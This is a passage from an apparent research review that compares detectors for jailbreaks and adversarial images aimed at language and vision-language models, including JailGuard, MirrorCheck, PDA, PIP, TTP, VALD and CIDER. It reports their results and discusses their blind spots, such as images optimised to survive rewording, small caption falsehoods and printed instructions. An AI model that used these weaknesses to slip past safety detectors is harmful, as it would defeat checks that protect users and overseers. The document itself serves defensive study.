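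So the higher recall comes more from the measure of disagreement than from the choice of alterations. But the comparison favours JailGuard, because in this version of the vote, stopped attacks are identified by refusal phrases. Hijacking usually doesn't trigger a refusal, since the planted task may be harmless. SmoothLLM's best version caught 94% of template jailbreaks but only 6% to 12% of each type of hijacking. If jailbreaks are the only concern, the vote compares better with JailGuard than its overall score suggests.

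### How many copies are enough?

Because a single odd answer can trigger the detector, using more copies should increase both recall and false alarms. If each of N copies has an independent chance p of getting an answthat differs enough to trigger the detector, the chance of a flag is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an attack with p = 1/8, that is 41% with four copies, 66% with eight and 99% with 32. For a harmless input with p = 0.02, the chance of a false alarm is 8%, 15% and 48% for the same numbers of copies. The formula ignores how the divergence shrinks as N grows.

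An earlier version of the paper compared four copies with eight on the full dataset. With four, the default mix's recall fell from 86.10% to 82.25% on text and from 88.25% to 72.50% on images. Accuracy fell by 1.17 percentage points on text and 5.30 on images. Halving the number of model calls therefore reduces detection only slightly on text, but on images it more than doubles the share of attacks missed, from 11.75% to 27.5%.

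These figures also imply that the false alarm rate on harmless images fell only slightly, from about 21% to 19%. If every harmless input had the same small chance of an odd answer, the rate should have nearly halved. More likely, some harmless inputs, such as open-ended requests for suggestions, produce different answers almost every time, so four copies are enough to trigger the detector.

In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues tested 2 to 32 copies on a smaller sample of 1,000 text items and 200 images. The default mix's recall rose from 66% to 100% on text and from 60% to 100% on images. For most alterations, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies, then fell as false alarms increased. They recommend eight copies by default and four to six when computing power is limited, although their image results give reason to be wary of using four.

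### Tuning and dependence on the model

Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mixes using 70% of the dataset, but their main results cover the whole dataset. They had therefore already used at least 70% of the items in those results to set up the detector. The normal practice is to report results only on the remaining 30%.

The inflation is probably modest. A threshold is a single number, and fitting it on 7,000 text items leaves little room to overfit. Its exact value also isn't critical, since accuracy on text stays near 80% for most alterations as the threshold moves from 0.01 to 0.1. Choosing a mix of alterations leaves more room to overfit. Using the same three text alterations with random probabilities lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 83.0%, and drawing alterations at random from all the text alterations gave 82.3%. Both are well above SmoothLLM's 74.3%, so tuning can't account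 for most of the improvement over SmoothLLM.

The image result deserves more caution. Only about 700 items were available for tuning, and accuracy was best in a narrower range of thresholds, between 0.01 and 0.03. The mix of alterations beat the best single alteration by only 18 images, an advantage that could easily come from having chosen the mix on mostly the same images.

A harder problem is that the tuning data and the remaining data contain the same types of attack, so even a clean split would show only how the detector does on new examples of familiar attacks. The work's first version, *A Mutation-Based Method for Multi-Modal Jailbreaking Attack Detection* (2023), gives a rough idea of how much the selection matters. It used 304 items covering ten types of attack and reported an accuracy of 89.38% on images and 85.42% on text. With the larger dataset, image accuracy is 6.5 points lower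 and text accuracy is slightly higher. The alterations also changed between the versions, so the new data may not be the only cause. Both versions tested only static attacks.

The settings also depend on the model. The text threshold came from GPT-3.5's answers and the image threshold from MiniGPT-4's. If another model varied its wording more, answers with the same meaning would be less similar, and the old threshold would flag more harmless inputs. A model that answers in a fixed format might need a lower threshold. Anyone who moves JailGuard to another model should set the threshold again using harmless and adversarial inputs collected for that model.

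JailGuard detects a jailbreak because the attack stops working on some altered copies, which then get a refusal or at least a different answer. A model without safety training would comply with the harmful request in every copy. Its eight answers would be as consistent as eight answers to a harmless request, so no threshold could separate the two. Zhang and colleagues suggest saving money by having a smaller model help answer the altered copies, but warn that detection may suffer if that model is less capable or hasn't had enough safety training.

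## Can a regenerated picture or a reworded question expose an attack?

An attack that changes a caption makes the model describe something that isn't in the picture. JailGuard can detect this only if blurring or rotating the picture changes the caption again. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) has a second model draw what the caption describes, then compares the drawing with the original picture. The results below are from the paper's 2026 revision.

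### From picture to caption and back

The target model first writes a caption for the input image. A text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion, then draws a new picture from the caption alone. An image encoder turns the two pictures into vectors, z_in for the input and z_gen for the new picture, and the detector computes their cosine similarity:

S = cos(z_in, z_gen)

It flags the image if S is below a threshold τ.

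Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog on a beach. Given an accurate caption, the generator produces a picture of a different dog on a different beach. Hardly any pixels match, but a good encoder gives the two pictures similar vectors, so the researchers compare vectors instead of pixels. If an attack makes the model write "a plate of pasta", the generator produces a picture of pasta and the similarity drops. Fares and colleagues liken the procedure to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the compressed form is the caption, and a poor reconstruction suggests an attack.

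CLIP could score the match between photograph and caption directly, with no generator. Fares and colleagues decided against this because earlier research had found that such models treat a sentence rather like a bag of words. The models detect which things a sentence mentions but are weak on positions and verbs, so "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" score much the same. In their tests, the direct comparison classified only 51% to 62% of images correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The basic version of MirrorCheck classified 66% to 98% correctly.

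The bag-of-words problem probably doesn't explain all of that gap. The false captions in the targeted attacks came from unrelated photographs, so the words alone, in any order, should often be enough to reveal the mismatch. But those attacks move the image's vector towards that of a picture that fits the false caption, which may also make the image match the caption more closely.

Fares and colleagues set τ at the value where recall exceeds the false-positive rate by the most. This requires known attacks, whereas feature squeezing used only harmless images to set its threshold. It also gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed attacks and a percentage point of false alarms. A service that receives very few adversarial images would want a stricter threshold for flagging images.

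### The randomised version

An attacker who knows the generator and the encoder can try to produce an image that fools both the target model and the comparison. The randomised version makes this harder. For each image, it picks one of several generators at random. It also picks one to ten image encoders from a larger collection and averages their similarity scores, adding a little fresh Gaussian noise to the encoders' weights each time. The adaptive tests discussed later examine how well this works against informed attackers.

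The randomness matters less against static attacks. Adding encoders helped slightly, with little improvement beyond five to seven. The strongest noise sometimes lowered accuracy, in one case from 94.3% to 85.8% on a single attack with three encoders.

Choosing encoders at random also makes the threshold τ harder to set, because each encoder has its own scale. In tests on UniDiffuser, a model that can both caption and generate pictures, the average similarity with one CLIP encoder was 0.720 for clean images and 0.414 for attacked ones. With another CLIP encoder, the averages were 0.818 and 0.628. A threshold of 0.6 would suit the first encoder but miss many of the attacks scored by the second. Fares and colleagues recommend calibrating τ for each choice of models, so a defender who draws encoders at random needs either many thresholds or a way to put the scores on a common scale.

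### How far apart the scores are

The researchers tested the randomised version on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images for each model and attack. The table shows average similarities with one encoder and the weakest noise, and the range of accuracy across all 15 combinations of number of encoders and noise strength. The transfer and query attacks are both targeted. The transfer attack uses only a public encoder, while the query attack also uses the model's own outputs. The white-box attack aims for any wrong answer.

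| Model and attack | Clean images | Attacked images | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, query | 0.729 | 0.380 | 90.3% to 99.0% |
| UniDiffuser, transfer | 0.721 | 0.502 | 85.8% to 94.3% |
| LLaVA, white-box | 0.680 | 0.539 | 72.8% to 84.5% |
| MiniGPT-4, transfer | 0.651 | 0.568 | 62.3% to 66.7% |

Across the seven vision-language models, accuracy ranged from 62% to 99%. On MiniGPT-4, the clean and attacked averages were only 0.083 apart, and the detector was not much better than guessing. All seven models predate 2025, and none is close to current systems.

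The scores of clean and attacked images also overlap considerably, which the averages don't show. In a test of the basic version on UniDiffuser, clean images scored from 0.241 to 0.931 and attacked images from 0.118 to 0.872, so no threshold could have separated them completely. The lowest-scoring clean image was well below the average attacked one. At the chosen threshold, the detector missed 8.3% of the attacked images and flagged 8.5% of the clean ones.

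One result for ordinary image classifiers is hard to reconcile with these. On the DenseNet classifier, clean images scored 0.543 on average and images from one attack scored 0.507. That gap is less than half of MiniGPT-4's, yet the reported detection accuracy is 86%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the curves would have to be about five times narrower than UniDiffuser's, and there is no obvious reason for this.

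With one encoder, attacked images given to UniDiffuser had a higher average similarity than clean ones (0.807 against 0.750), the opposite of what the test relies on, and accuracy fell to 37%. Fares and colleagues warn that this can happen when the defender compares pictures with the same encoder that the attacker used to make the perturbation. In that case, the attack has already moved the image's vector towards that of the false scene, and the generator draws that scene too. Averaging over five encoders restored accuracy to 87%. Switching to a different generator while keeping the same encoder restored it to 90%, so the shared encoder can't be the only cause.

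Fares and colleagues also compared MirrorCheck with other detectors, including a version of JailGuard adapted to these attacks. Under the query attack, the randomised MirrorCheck scored 99% on BLIP-2 and JailGuard scored 80%. JailGuard did better on MiniGPT-4, by 85% to 67%, and on OpenFlamingo, another early model, by 87% to 81%. The comparison favours MirrorCheck because, for ten of the twelve pairs of model and attack, its score equals the best result from the 15 settings on that pair, and a defender could not know in advance which setting would do best.

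Showing the same image to five different vision-language models and flagging disagreement, perhaps the simplest consistency test of all, scored only 57% to 70%.

### Answers that escape the comparison

MirrorCheck can catch captions that contradict the image. The further a false caption is from the real content, the less the picture regenerated from it should resemble the original, so attackers are harder to detect when a small falsehood is enough for their purpose. For example, a caption that gives the wrong number on a speed-limit sign, or says that a person is leaving a building instead of entering it, produces a picture much like the original.

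Comparing a photograph with a picture regenerated from its caption can miss attacks that aim at a harmful answer. A perturbation can make the model answer a dangerous request without affecting what it recognises in the photograph. The caption is then accurate, the regenerated picture matches, and the image passes. Regenerating the picture from the model's actual answer doesn't help much, because the comparison only makes sense when the answer describes the photograph. A list of instructions for committing fraud would probably produce a picture unlike the photograph, but so would a harmless answer such as "No" or "About twenty minutes".

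A harmful answer can be a correct description of the picture. If the attacker wants the model to read out a private address in a photograph, or to identify a chemical it should refuse to discuss, an accurate answer matches the picture and the check finds no contradiction. The check can also miss instructions printed across a picture, because a faithful caption describes a sign and its text, and the generator then draws a sign, so the new picture resembles the original.

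A vague caption can cause the check to miss an attack or flag a clean image. If an attack reduces the caption to "a street with some people", the generator draws an ordinary street, which may resemble the photograph closely enough to pass even though the caption omits whatever the attacker wanted hidden. A clean image can fail when the model's caption leaves out most of what the encoder detects. The tests used ordinary photographs. False alarms would probably be much more common with charts, screenshots and scanned forms, because a one-sentence caption can't contain enough detail for a generator to redraw them.

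### Rewording the question

A detector can also leave the image alone and change the question. The closest thing to a test of this is a defence called Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation (*PDA*; Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026). It repairs answers rather than flagging inputs, but its results give some idea of how well a detector based on rewording would work.

A text-only language model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests, first writes five paraphrases of the user's question. It then breaks each paraphrase into three simpler questions about single facts, such as whether a certain object is present or what colour it is. This model never receives the image, so the perturbation can't influence the wording. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions about the image, and the text-only model combines each group of three answers into one. That leaves five candidate answers, ŷ_1 to ŷ_5. The final answer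 is the one with the most votes, where the vote for an answer y is

E(y) = Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = y]

The bracket counts 1 when candidate i equals y and 0 otherwise.

Xu, Luo and Liu tested this on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, with a static attack and a budget of 2/255. The figures are for its 7-billion-parameter version. VQA-v2 is a set of questions about photographs, and ImageNet-D is a set of generated pictures of objects in unusual settings.

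| | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Clean, with PDA | Attacked, with PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 86.2% | 44.5% | 87.1% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet-D | 62.5% | 24.8% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

PDA helped far less with captions, recovering only about a fifth of the quality lost to the attack. It still helped on the two question-answering tasks as the perturbation grew. At 8/255, the undefended model answered 39% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly, and the defended model answered 72%. A larger budget lets the attacker push the image further past the decision boundary for one question, but a reworded question may have a different boundary.

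How the question changes seems to matter more than how often the defender asks it. Sampling several answers to the same question and taking a vote raised accuracy on attacked VQA-v2 images only from 45% to 49%. Voting over ten rewordings of the question, in the style of the semantic-smoothing defence for text jailbreaks, reached 45% to 46%. But on ImageNet-D, a simpler form of PDA without sub-questions did as well as the full procedure. This version replaces the answer options with corresponding ones, such as "chest area" and "leg area" for "t-shirt" and "jeans". A likely reason is that the attack pushes the model towards particular words, and loses much of its effect when those words are no longer among the options.

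### From repairing answers to flagging inputs

The simplest detector built on PDA would flag an input whenever the final vote differs from the model's first answer. PDA raises accuracy on attacked ImageNet-D images by 32.2 percentage points, so this detector would flag at least 32.2% of them. PDA also raises accuracy on clean images by 13.3 points, so the detector would raise a false alarm on at least 13.3% of those, because it would flag even the corrections that make PDA useful as a defence.

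VQA-v2 looks more promising. By the same reasoning, the detector would flag at least 30.9% of attacked inputs and at least 0.9% of clean ones. The actual false-positive rate could be much higher, because PDA could correct some answers and spoil as many others without changing accuracy. If the first answer and the vote are each right about 86% to 87% of the time, they could differ on up to 27% of clean questions.

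A more sensitive detector would look at how the five candidates split. Xu, Luo and Liu show attacked pictures where the vote was four to one, and one where it was three to two. Building such a detector would require knowing how often harmless inputs cause similar splits, but their results give only accuracies after the vote.

Another of their examples shows that the detector must include the answer to the original question. The attacked model answers that a soup is creamy, but answers no when asked separately whether it is smooth, thick or rich. The answers to the three rewordings conflict with the original answer but match one another, so a score like JailGuard's, which uses only the altered copies, would pass the image.

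The same example shows how rewording can cause false alarms, since a soup can be creamy without being thick. In another case, a question about a purple tie is reworded twice, once with "lavender" and once with "violet". Given a clean picture of a deep purple tie, a model could reasonably answer yes to the original question and no to the one about lavender.

Poor rewording can reduce accuracy more than the attack does. Ovis2, a newer vision-language model, answered 88.0% of VQA-v2 questions correctly under attack with no defence. Accuracy fell to 61.2% when a shortened form of PDA used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to reword the questions and combine the answers. With the other three language models tested, accuracy was between 89% and 90%. In a detector, a weak rewording model would make answers disagree for reasons unrelated to the image.

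PDA also only partly undoes the attack. With the defence, accuracy on attacked images is still 11.7 points lower than on clean images for VQA-v2 and 18.8 points lower for ImageNet-D. In many of the cases where the attack still works, most of the rewordings presumably produced the same wrong answer, which a consistency test would accept.

Randomly altering the image, without rewording the question, works nearly as well as PDA. On attacked ImageNet-D images, LLaVA's accuracy was 55% with image changes alone, 57% with PDA and 67% with both. On VQA-v2, the figures were 70%, 75% and 80%. The two kinds of variant therefore seem to catch partly different failures, which is a reason for a detector to use both.

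Xu, Luo and Liu also tested commercial models on adversarial images made using LLaVA. PDA raised accuracy on ImageNet-D from 67% to 76% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 70% for Claude. It is unclear how much of these gains came from countering the attack, because PDA also improved LLaVA's accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images, and there are no clean-image results for the commercial models.

### Images made to survive rewording

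Any test based on rewording assumes that the attack depends on the question. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, found that images optimised with a single prompt rarely fool a model given a different one, but images optimised over many prompts can still mislead it when the prompt changes. Such an image could produce the same false answer to the original question and every rewording, so a consistency test would fail to detect it.

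PDA held up fairly well against attacks that accounted for its rewordings. Accuracy fell from 57% to between 53% and 55% on ImageNet-D, and from 75% to between 70% and 74% on VQA-v2. Stronger attacks may be possible, because the version that accounted for both paraphrases and sub-questions should have lowered accuracy the most, but on VQA-v2 it lowered it the least.

### A question whose answer doesn't matter

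Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, also ask the model an extra question, unrelated to the image or to what the user asked, but they ignore the answer. Their standard question is "Is there a clock?"

The researchers record the model's attention as it produces the first word of its answer. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The main model in their tests, InstructBLIP, represents a picture as 32 image tokens and has 32 layers, each of which computes several sets of weights in parallel. The researchers keep only the largest weight for each image token in each layer, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, then labels the pattern as clean or adversarial. They trained it on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes,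 and attacked versions of the same photographs.

This works because clean images produce fairly regular patterns for yes-or-no questions, though less regular ones for questions about numbers or open-ended questions. A perturbation disturbs the pattern whether or not the picture contains a clock. A decision tree that used only two of the 1,024 numbers still caught 90% of attacks, with false alarms on 15% of clean images.

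PIP compares no answers, so it isn't a consistency test. It needs only one extra run of the model, but it requires access to the model's internals and examples of attacks for training. Each model needs its own detector because the layout of the attention weights differs between models.

On new COCO photographs attacked in the same way as the training images, PIP caught 96.5% of the attacks and flagged 1% of clean images. On ImageNet images, it still caught 93.8% of the attacks but flagged 10% of clean images. With ten clean ImageNet images for each adversarial one, about half of the images it flagged were clean.

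The false-positive rate was also 10% in one of the COCO tests, in which the attack targeted the image encoder instead of the language model's output. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training and test attacks. That can't be the reason if the clean images were the same, because the false-positive rate depends only on how the detector classifies clean images. A third kind of attack, also absent from the training data, left the rate on COCO at 1%. The rise on ImageNet is better explained by the unfamiliar photographs. If they are the cause, a defender should train PIP on images like those its users send.

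To reduce false alarms, the researchers recheck suspicious images with two additional irrelevant questions, each with its own classifier. On ImageNet, requiring all three classifiers to agree lowered the false-positive rate to 5.7%, but also reduced recall for attacks on the language model's output to 90.3%.

PIP also caught 98% to 100% of images from a black-box attack made to fool commercial chatbots, with false-positive rates between 4% and 11% depending on the model. It did much worse on faint perturbations. When trained on attacks at 8/255, it caught 98.5% of attacks at 16/255, 83% at 4/255 and 38% at 2/255. In the PDA experiments, perturbations of 2/255 were enough to halve LLaVA's accuracy. Stronger attacks can be harder for a consistency test to catch, but they disturb the attention pattern more. All of these attacks were static, and none was designed to keep the attention pattern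 normal.

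## Can instability be measured before the model writes an answer?

JailGuard needs eight full answers to check one input, and generating an answer takes much longer than encoding an image. Kadvil and colleagues measured 1.8 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 to caption an image on one graphics card. Encoding ten altered copies brought the total to 1.9 seconds, while captioning them took another 18 seconds. A detector can therefore save most of the time a consistency test takes by comparing embeddings, the vectors the image encoder produces, instead of answers. The result also doesn't depend on how the model words its answers or how readily it refuses.

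Three of the detectors below, TTP, VALD and CIDER, only need a threshold on a similarity score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response-profile detector is a classifier trained on examples of attacks, so it has to be tested on kinds of attack that weren't in its training data.

### Padding the image

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *TTP* (short for test-time padding), use only one variant, the same picture with a border around it. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings:

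s = cos(F(x), F(pad(x)))

F is CLIP's image encoder. The detector flags the image if s is 0.8 or less, and this threshold is the same for every dataset and every version of CLIP.

The tests used eight datasets, including pets, aircraft and satellite images, and a static attack of 100 steps with a budget of 4/255. On one version of CLIP, the detector correctly classified an average of 98.5% of images as clean or attacked with a black border, 98.7% with a white one and 95.8% with a border of random pixels. The lowest figure for the black border was 95.7%, on photographs of textures. These figures pool clean and attacked images, so recall and the false-positive rate can't be worked out from them. But false alarms can't have done much harm, because CLIP's average accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.4% to 57.1%.

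Attacked images moved further than clean ones in this test, the opposite of what Xing and colleagues found when they added weak noise to CLIP's images. The two results are compatible because weak noise leaves the picture in place, while a border moves it relative to the frame and presumably shrinks it too, since CLIP takes images of a fixed size. Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that the attack draws the encoder's attention away from the object and the border partly restores it. The gap between clean and attacked images widens as the border grows, then narrows once the border is large enough to disturb clean images as well.

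Xing and colleagues' detector flags an image if noise of up to 4/255 moves its embedding by less than 20% of the embedding's length. Li and colleagues found that the detector's accuracy was poor and varied widely across datasets and versions of CLIP. They used the default threshold throughout, and resetting it on clean images for each version might have improved accuracy.

Li and colleagues also tested other attacks. They reported only CLIP's accuracy under these attacks, but that is enough to calculate a minimum detection rate. On photographs of flowers, DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, reduced accuracy to 0.4%, and TTP raised it to 56.4%. TTP changes answers only for images it flags, so it must have flagged at least 56% of the attacked images. For a one-step attack on the texture photographs, the minimum calculated the same way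 is only 24%.

When TTP flags an image, it adjusts the border and combines predictions over several altered copies rather than rejecting the image. This raised average accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 39.7%. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025, ICML 2026) uses consistency only to correct predictions. Its method adds a small corrective perturbation to the image, guided by CLIP's average prediction over altered copies, and steers the embedding away from the most easily confused labels. Average accuracy on attacked images from 16 datasets rose from 2.7% to 51.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.3 points. The attack budget was only 1/255, so the 51.7% isn't comparable with TTP's 39.7%.

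### Checking embeddings first and answers second

The results above are for CLIP used as a classifier. VALD applies the same idea to models that write captions. It makes ten altered copies of the image using a mix of large crops, random pixel masking, blurring and JPEG compression, and the model's own vision encoder processes them all in one batch. If the copies' embeddings are similar enough on average to the original's, the image passes and the model answers as usual. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that 5% of them fail.

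When an image fails, the model captions the original and all ten copies, and JailGuard's divergence score compares the captions. If they disagree, Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, merges them into one caption that keeps what most of them share.

The tests used 1,000 COCO photographs and three static attacks, each with a perturbation budget of 16/255, that make a model write a false caption. MF-ii and MixAttack use the vision encoder's weights. M-Attack targets closed models and is designed to survive cropping.

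| Model | Clean images passed | Recall, MF-ii | Recall, MixAttack | Recall, M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.0% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Detection was worst on Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three models. Kadvil and colleagues say that most of the missed images were failed attacks that hardly changed the caption, and their figures support this. On Qwen3-VL under MixAttack, the average similarity between captions and a correct description was 0.565 with no defence, 0.704 with VALD and 0.705 when the defence treated every image as suspicious. Correcting the 8.8% of images that VALD missed would have raised their scores by only about 0.01 on average.

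Mixing variants matters because an attack can be built to survive any one of them. When the defence used only crops, LLaVA's captions of M-Attack images scored 0.359, no better than the 0.360 they scored with no defence. When it used only blurring, they scored 0.707.

The reported pass rates and timings are enough to work out the average cost of a clean image:

| Last stage reached | Share of clean images | Time per image | Contribution to average |
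|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding check | 95% | 1.9 s | 1.81 s |
| Comparison of captions | 1% | 20.1 s | 0.20 s |
| Merging of captions | 4% | 22.9 s | 0.92 s |

The total is 2.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for an undefended model. Nearly all attacked images go through every stage. If a share *a* of the images is adversarial, the average time in seconds is

T(a) = (1 − a) · 2.9 + a · 22.9

That gives 12.9 seconds when half of the images are adversarial, 3.9 when 5% are, and 3.1 when 1% are. Kadvil and colleagues measured 12.8 to 12.9 seconds at 50% and 3.8 at 5%. Without the embedding check, every image would take at least 20 seconds.

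Comparing the captions clears at most a fifth of the clean images that reach that stage, so the embedding check accounts for nearly all of the separation between clean images and attacks. Most of the extra time for clean images also comes from the 5% that fail the embedding check. That share depends on how well the threshold suits the images. With the COCO threshold, VALD flagged more clean images on Flickr8k, another photo collection, although it still caught nearly all of the attacks. If 20% of clean images failed the embedding check and went through every stage, the average clean image would take 6.1 seconds.

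### Comparing the image with the request

In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) introduce CIDER, a detector for images designed to get harmful requests answered. VALD's tests didn't include such images. Xu, Qi and colleagues reasoned that the perturbation in such an image carries some of the request's harmful content, which should bring the image's embedding closer to the request's. They found that adversarial images were almost always closer to a given harmful request than clean images were. But similarity varied so much between requests that no single cut-off could separate the two groups.

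CIDER therefore measures how much the similarity falls when a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, cleans the picture:

drop = cos(E_request, E_image) − cos(E_request, E_denoised)

CIDER computes the embeddings E with LLaVA-1.5's encoders, regardless of which model it is protecting. The denoiser runs for 350 steps, and CIDER computes the drop after every 50. It flags the image if any drop exceeds the threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of clean images paired with harmful requests pass.

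CIDER caught 79.7% of 800 adversarial pairs of image and request. The pairs came from 160 requests, with five adversarial images per request, so the result is better evidence of how CIDER handles varied requests than of how it handles varied images. The detection rate was 81.4% on another set of harmful requests and 93.9% on images from a second optimisation-based attack. CIDER was not trained on either attack.

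CIDER cut the share of pairs that got a harmful answer from 60% to 0% on LLaVA and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. It misses the same fifth of the pairs whichever model it protects. None of those missed pairs got a harmful answer from LLaVA, but nearly half did from MiniGPT-4.

Xu and colleagues ran JailGuard on the same kind of attack, with five different models supplying its answers:

| Detector | Model supplying the answers | Adversarial pairs detected |
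|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | InstructBLIP | 32.3% |
| JailGuard | LLaVA-1.5 | 39.5% |
| JailGuard | MiniGPT-4 | 69.5% |
| JailGuard | Qwen-VL | 77.5% |
| JailGuard | GPT-4V | 94.0% |
| CIDER | none needed | 79.7% |

They attribute JailGuard's wide range to differences in safety training. This fits GPT-4V, because JailGuard flags any input for which every altered copy gets a refusal. It fits InstructBLIP less well, since that model seldom gave harmful answers even without a defence. Perhaps many of its answers were neither harmful nor refusals, which would leave JailGuard little to detect. The comparison leaves out false-positive rates, so it can't show which detector better distinguishes harmful inputs from harmless ones. CIDER is clearly faster. LLaVA took 6.4 seconds per input on its own, 7.4 with CIDER and 53.2 with JailGuard.

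CIDER is fast, but the models it protected scored about 30% lower on MM-Vet, a benchmark of harmless questions about images. If wrongful refusals caused the whole loss, CIDER was rejecting harmless inputs at roughly six times the 5% rate it was calibrated for. The calibration is a likely cause, because it paired clean photographs with unrelated harmful requests. An ordinary question is usually about something in the picture, so the similarity between text and image starts higher and can fall further when the denoiser removes detail. Anyone using CIDER should therefore calibrate its threshold on harmless questions as well.

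Xu and colleagues also tried letting the model answer from the denoised picture instead of refusing. This hardly affected performance on ordinary inputs, but it made the defence much weaker, because denoised adversarial images could still lead the model to answer harmful requests.

### Learning from examples of attacks

A fixed threshold requires the defender to know in advance whether an attack will raise or lower the score. The defender can get this wrong, because attacked images move too much under some alterations and too little under others. A classifier can learn the direction from examples.

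Vashagh and Razavi-Far take this approach with CLIP-style models. Only two of their detector's 43 numbers measure stability directly. One is the average similarity between the image's embedding and those of three copies altered by slight shifts, blurring and contrast changes. The other is the average change in the image's similarities to the 70 fixed phrases. Most of the rest measure how those similarities are spread over seven subject categories, how they differ between related phrases and how far they depart from what clean images produce.

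On CIFAR-10, the simplest version of the detector, which uses only the category statistics, had 74% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. Adding the two stability numbers raised recall to 88%, compared with 84% when the relations between phrases were added instead and 76% when the departures from clean images were added. Using the altered copies increased the running time from 13 to 29 milliseconds per image.

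For the standard tests, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a separate detector for each attack. They then tested detectors trained only on PGD, a repeated-step attack, against four other attacks without retraining. The table averages their AUROC figures over three datasets and three versions of the model.

| Attack in the test | Detector trained on that attack | Detector trained only on PGD |
|---|---|---|
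| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| CW | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 |

The loss is smallest for AutoAttack, a standard suite that includes PGD-like attacks. MI-FGSM is PGD with momentum added. The loss is largest for Flow, which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours. CW also differs from PGD, because it is designed to keep the total change small.

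These are good results for unfamiliar attacks, but a detector can have a high AUROC and still have fairly low recall, as the simplest version did. The detectors trained on PGD may therefore miss many CW and Flow attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, although Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report recall for those attacks. All four attacks try to change CLIP's label for the picture, so the experiment doesn't test whether the detectors work on attacks with a different aim, such as getting a harmful request answered.

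### When the embedding and the answer disagree

In a generative model, the language model can respond strongly to a small change in the image embedding or hardly at all to a large one. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small generative model, after harmless changes to pictures used in multiple-choice questions. Padding or cropping changed the answer in 6.5% of trials, and 17% of pictures had at least one changed answer. Yet the model's internal state just before answering had a similarity of about 0.99 to its state for the unaltered picture. Writing an instruction such as "Answer is X" on the picture lowered the similarity to 0.866, but the answer stayed the same in 81% of trials.

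Wani and colleagues measured the last layer of the language model, whereas TTP and VALD measure the output of the image encoder, so the results aren't a direct test of either detector. The results do show that a threshold set for one part of a model can't be reused for another. TTP would not flag an image with a similarity of 0.866, but in Qwen3-VL-2B's last layer, that value was close to the typical similarity between unrelated pictures.

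A small margin is only one possible reason a tiny shift can change an answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) shows a case in which moving a picture sideways by a few pixels caused large swings in the probability of "yes", not just small changes around 50%. Larger models of the time had the same problem. Sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 19% of the pictures tested.

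Embedding tests may therefore raise fewer false alarms on harmless inputs. If the answer changes but the embedding hardly moves, a test that compares answers may flag the picture, while a test that compares embeddings lets it through. The same insensitivity is a weakness when the attack works through the language model. An instruction in large letters stays legible in slightly altered copies of a picture, so the encoder should give all the copies similar embeddings. Those embeddings can be accurate even when the attack succeeds, because the model follows or ignores the instruction at a later stage. In Wani and colleagues' tests, written instructions changed the answer three times as often as random strings in the same position, so most of the effect came from what the words meant.

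An embedding test of the image also can't detect a jailbreak written entirely in the user's prompt, because the accompanying photograph may be ordinary. Xu and colleagues limit their claims for CIDER to images made by optimisation, and VALD's tests cover only images that cause false captions. VALD's cascade makes the problem worse for other attacks, because an image with a stable embedding skips the comparison of answers that might have exposed the attack.

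## How does a gradient test work on an image classifier?

The detectors described so far estimate a model's sensitivity by altering the input and running the model again. A defender with white-box access can instead compute the sensitivity at the original input using backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train neural networks. A single backward pass gives the rate at which the output would change with each pixel value. The four tests below date from 2018 to 2023, and none of them protected a vision-language model.

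### From an image to a score

A classifier computes a score z_i, called a logit, for each label i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In training, the developers know the correct label y and measure the error with the cross-entropy loss:

L = −ln p_y

The loss is close to 0 when the network gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Backpropagation works back from the loss through the layers, computing how fast the loss changes with each quantity it reaches.

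A detector doesn't have the correct label, so it treats the predicted label as correct and computes the loss for that label. It then reduces the gradient to a single number, usually the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). The defender sets a threshold so that, say, 5% of clean images exceed it.

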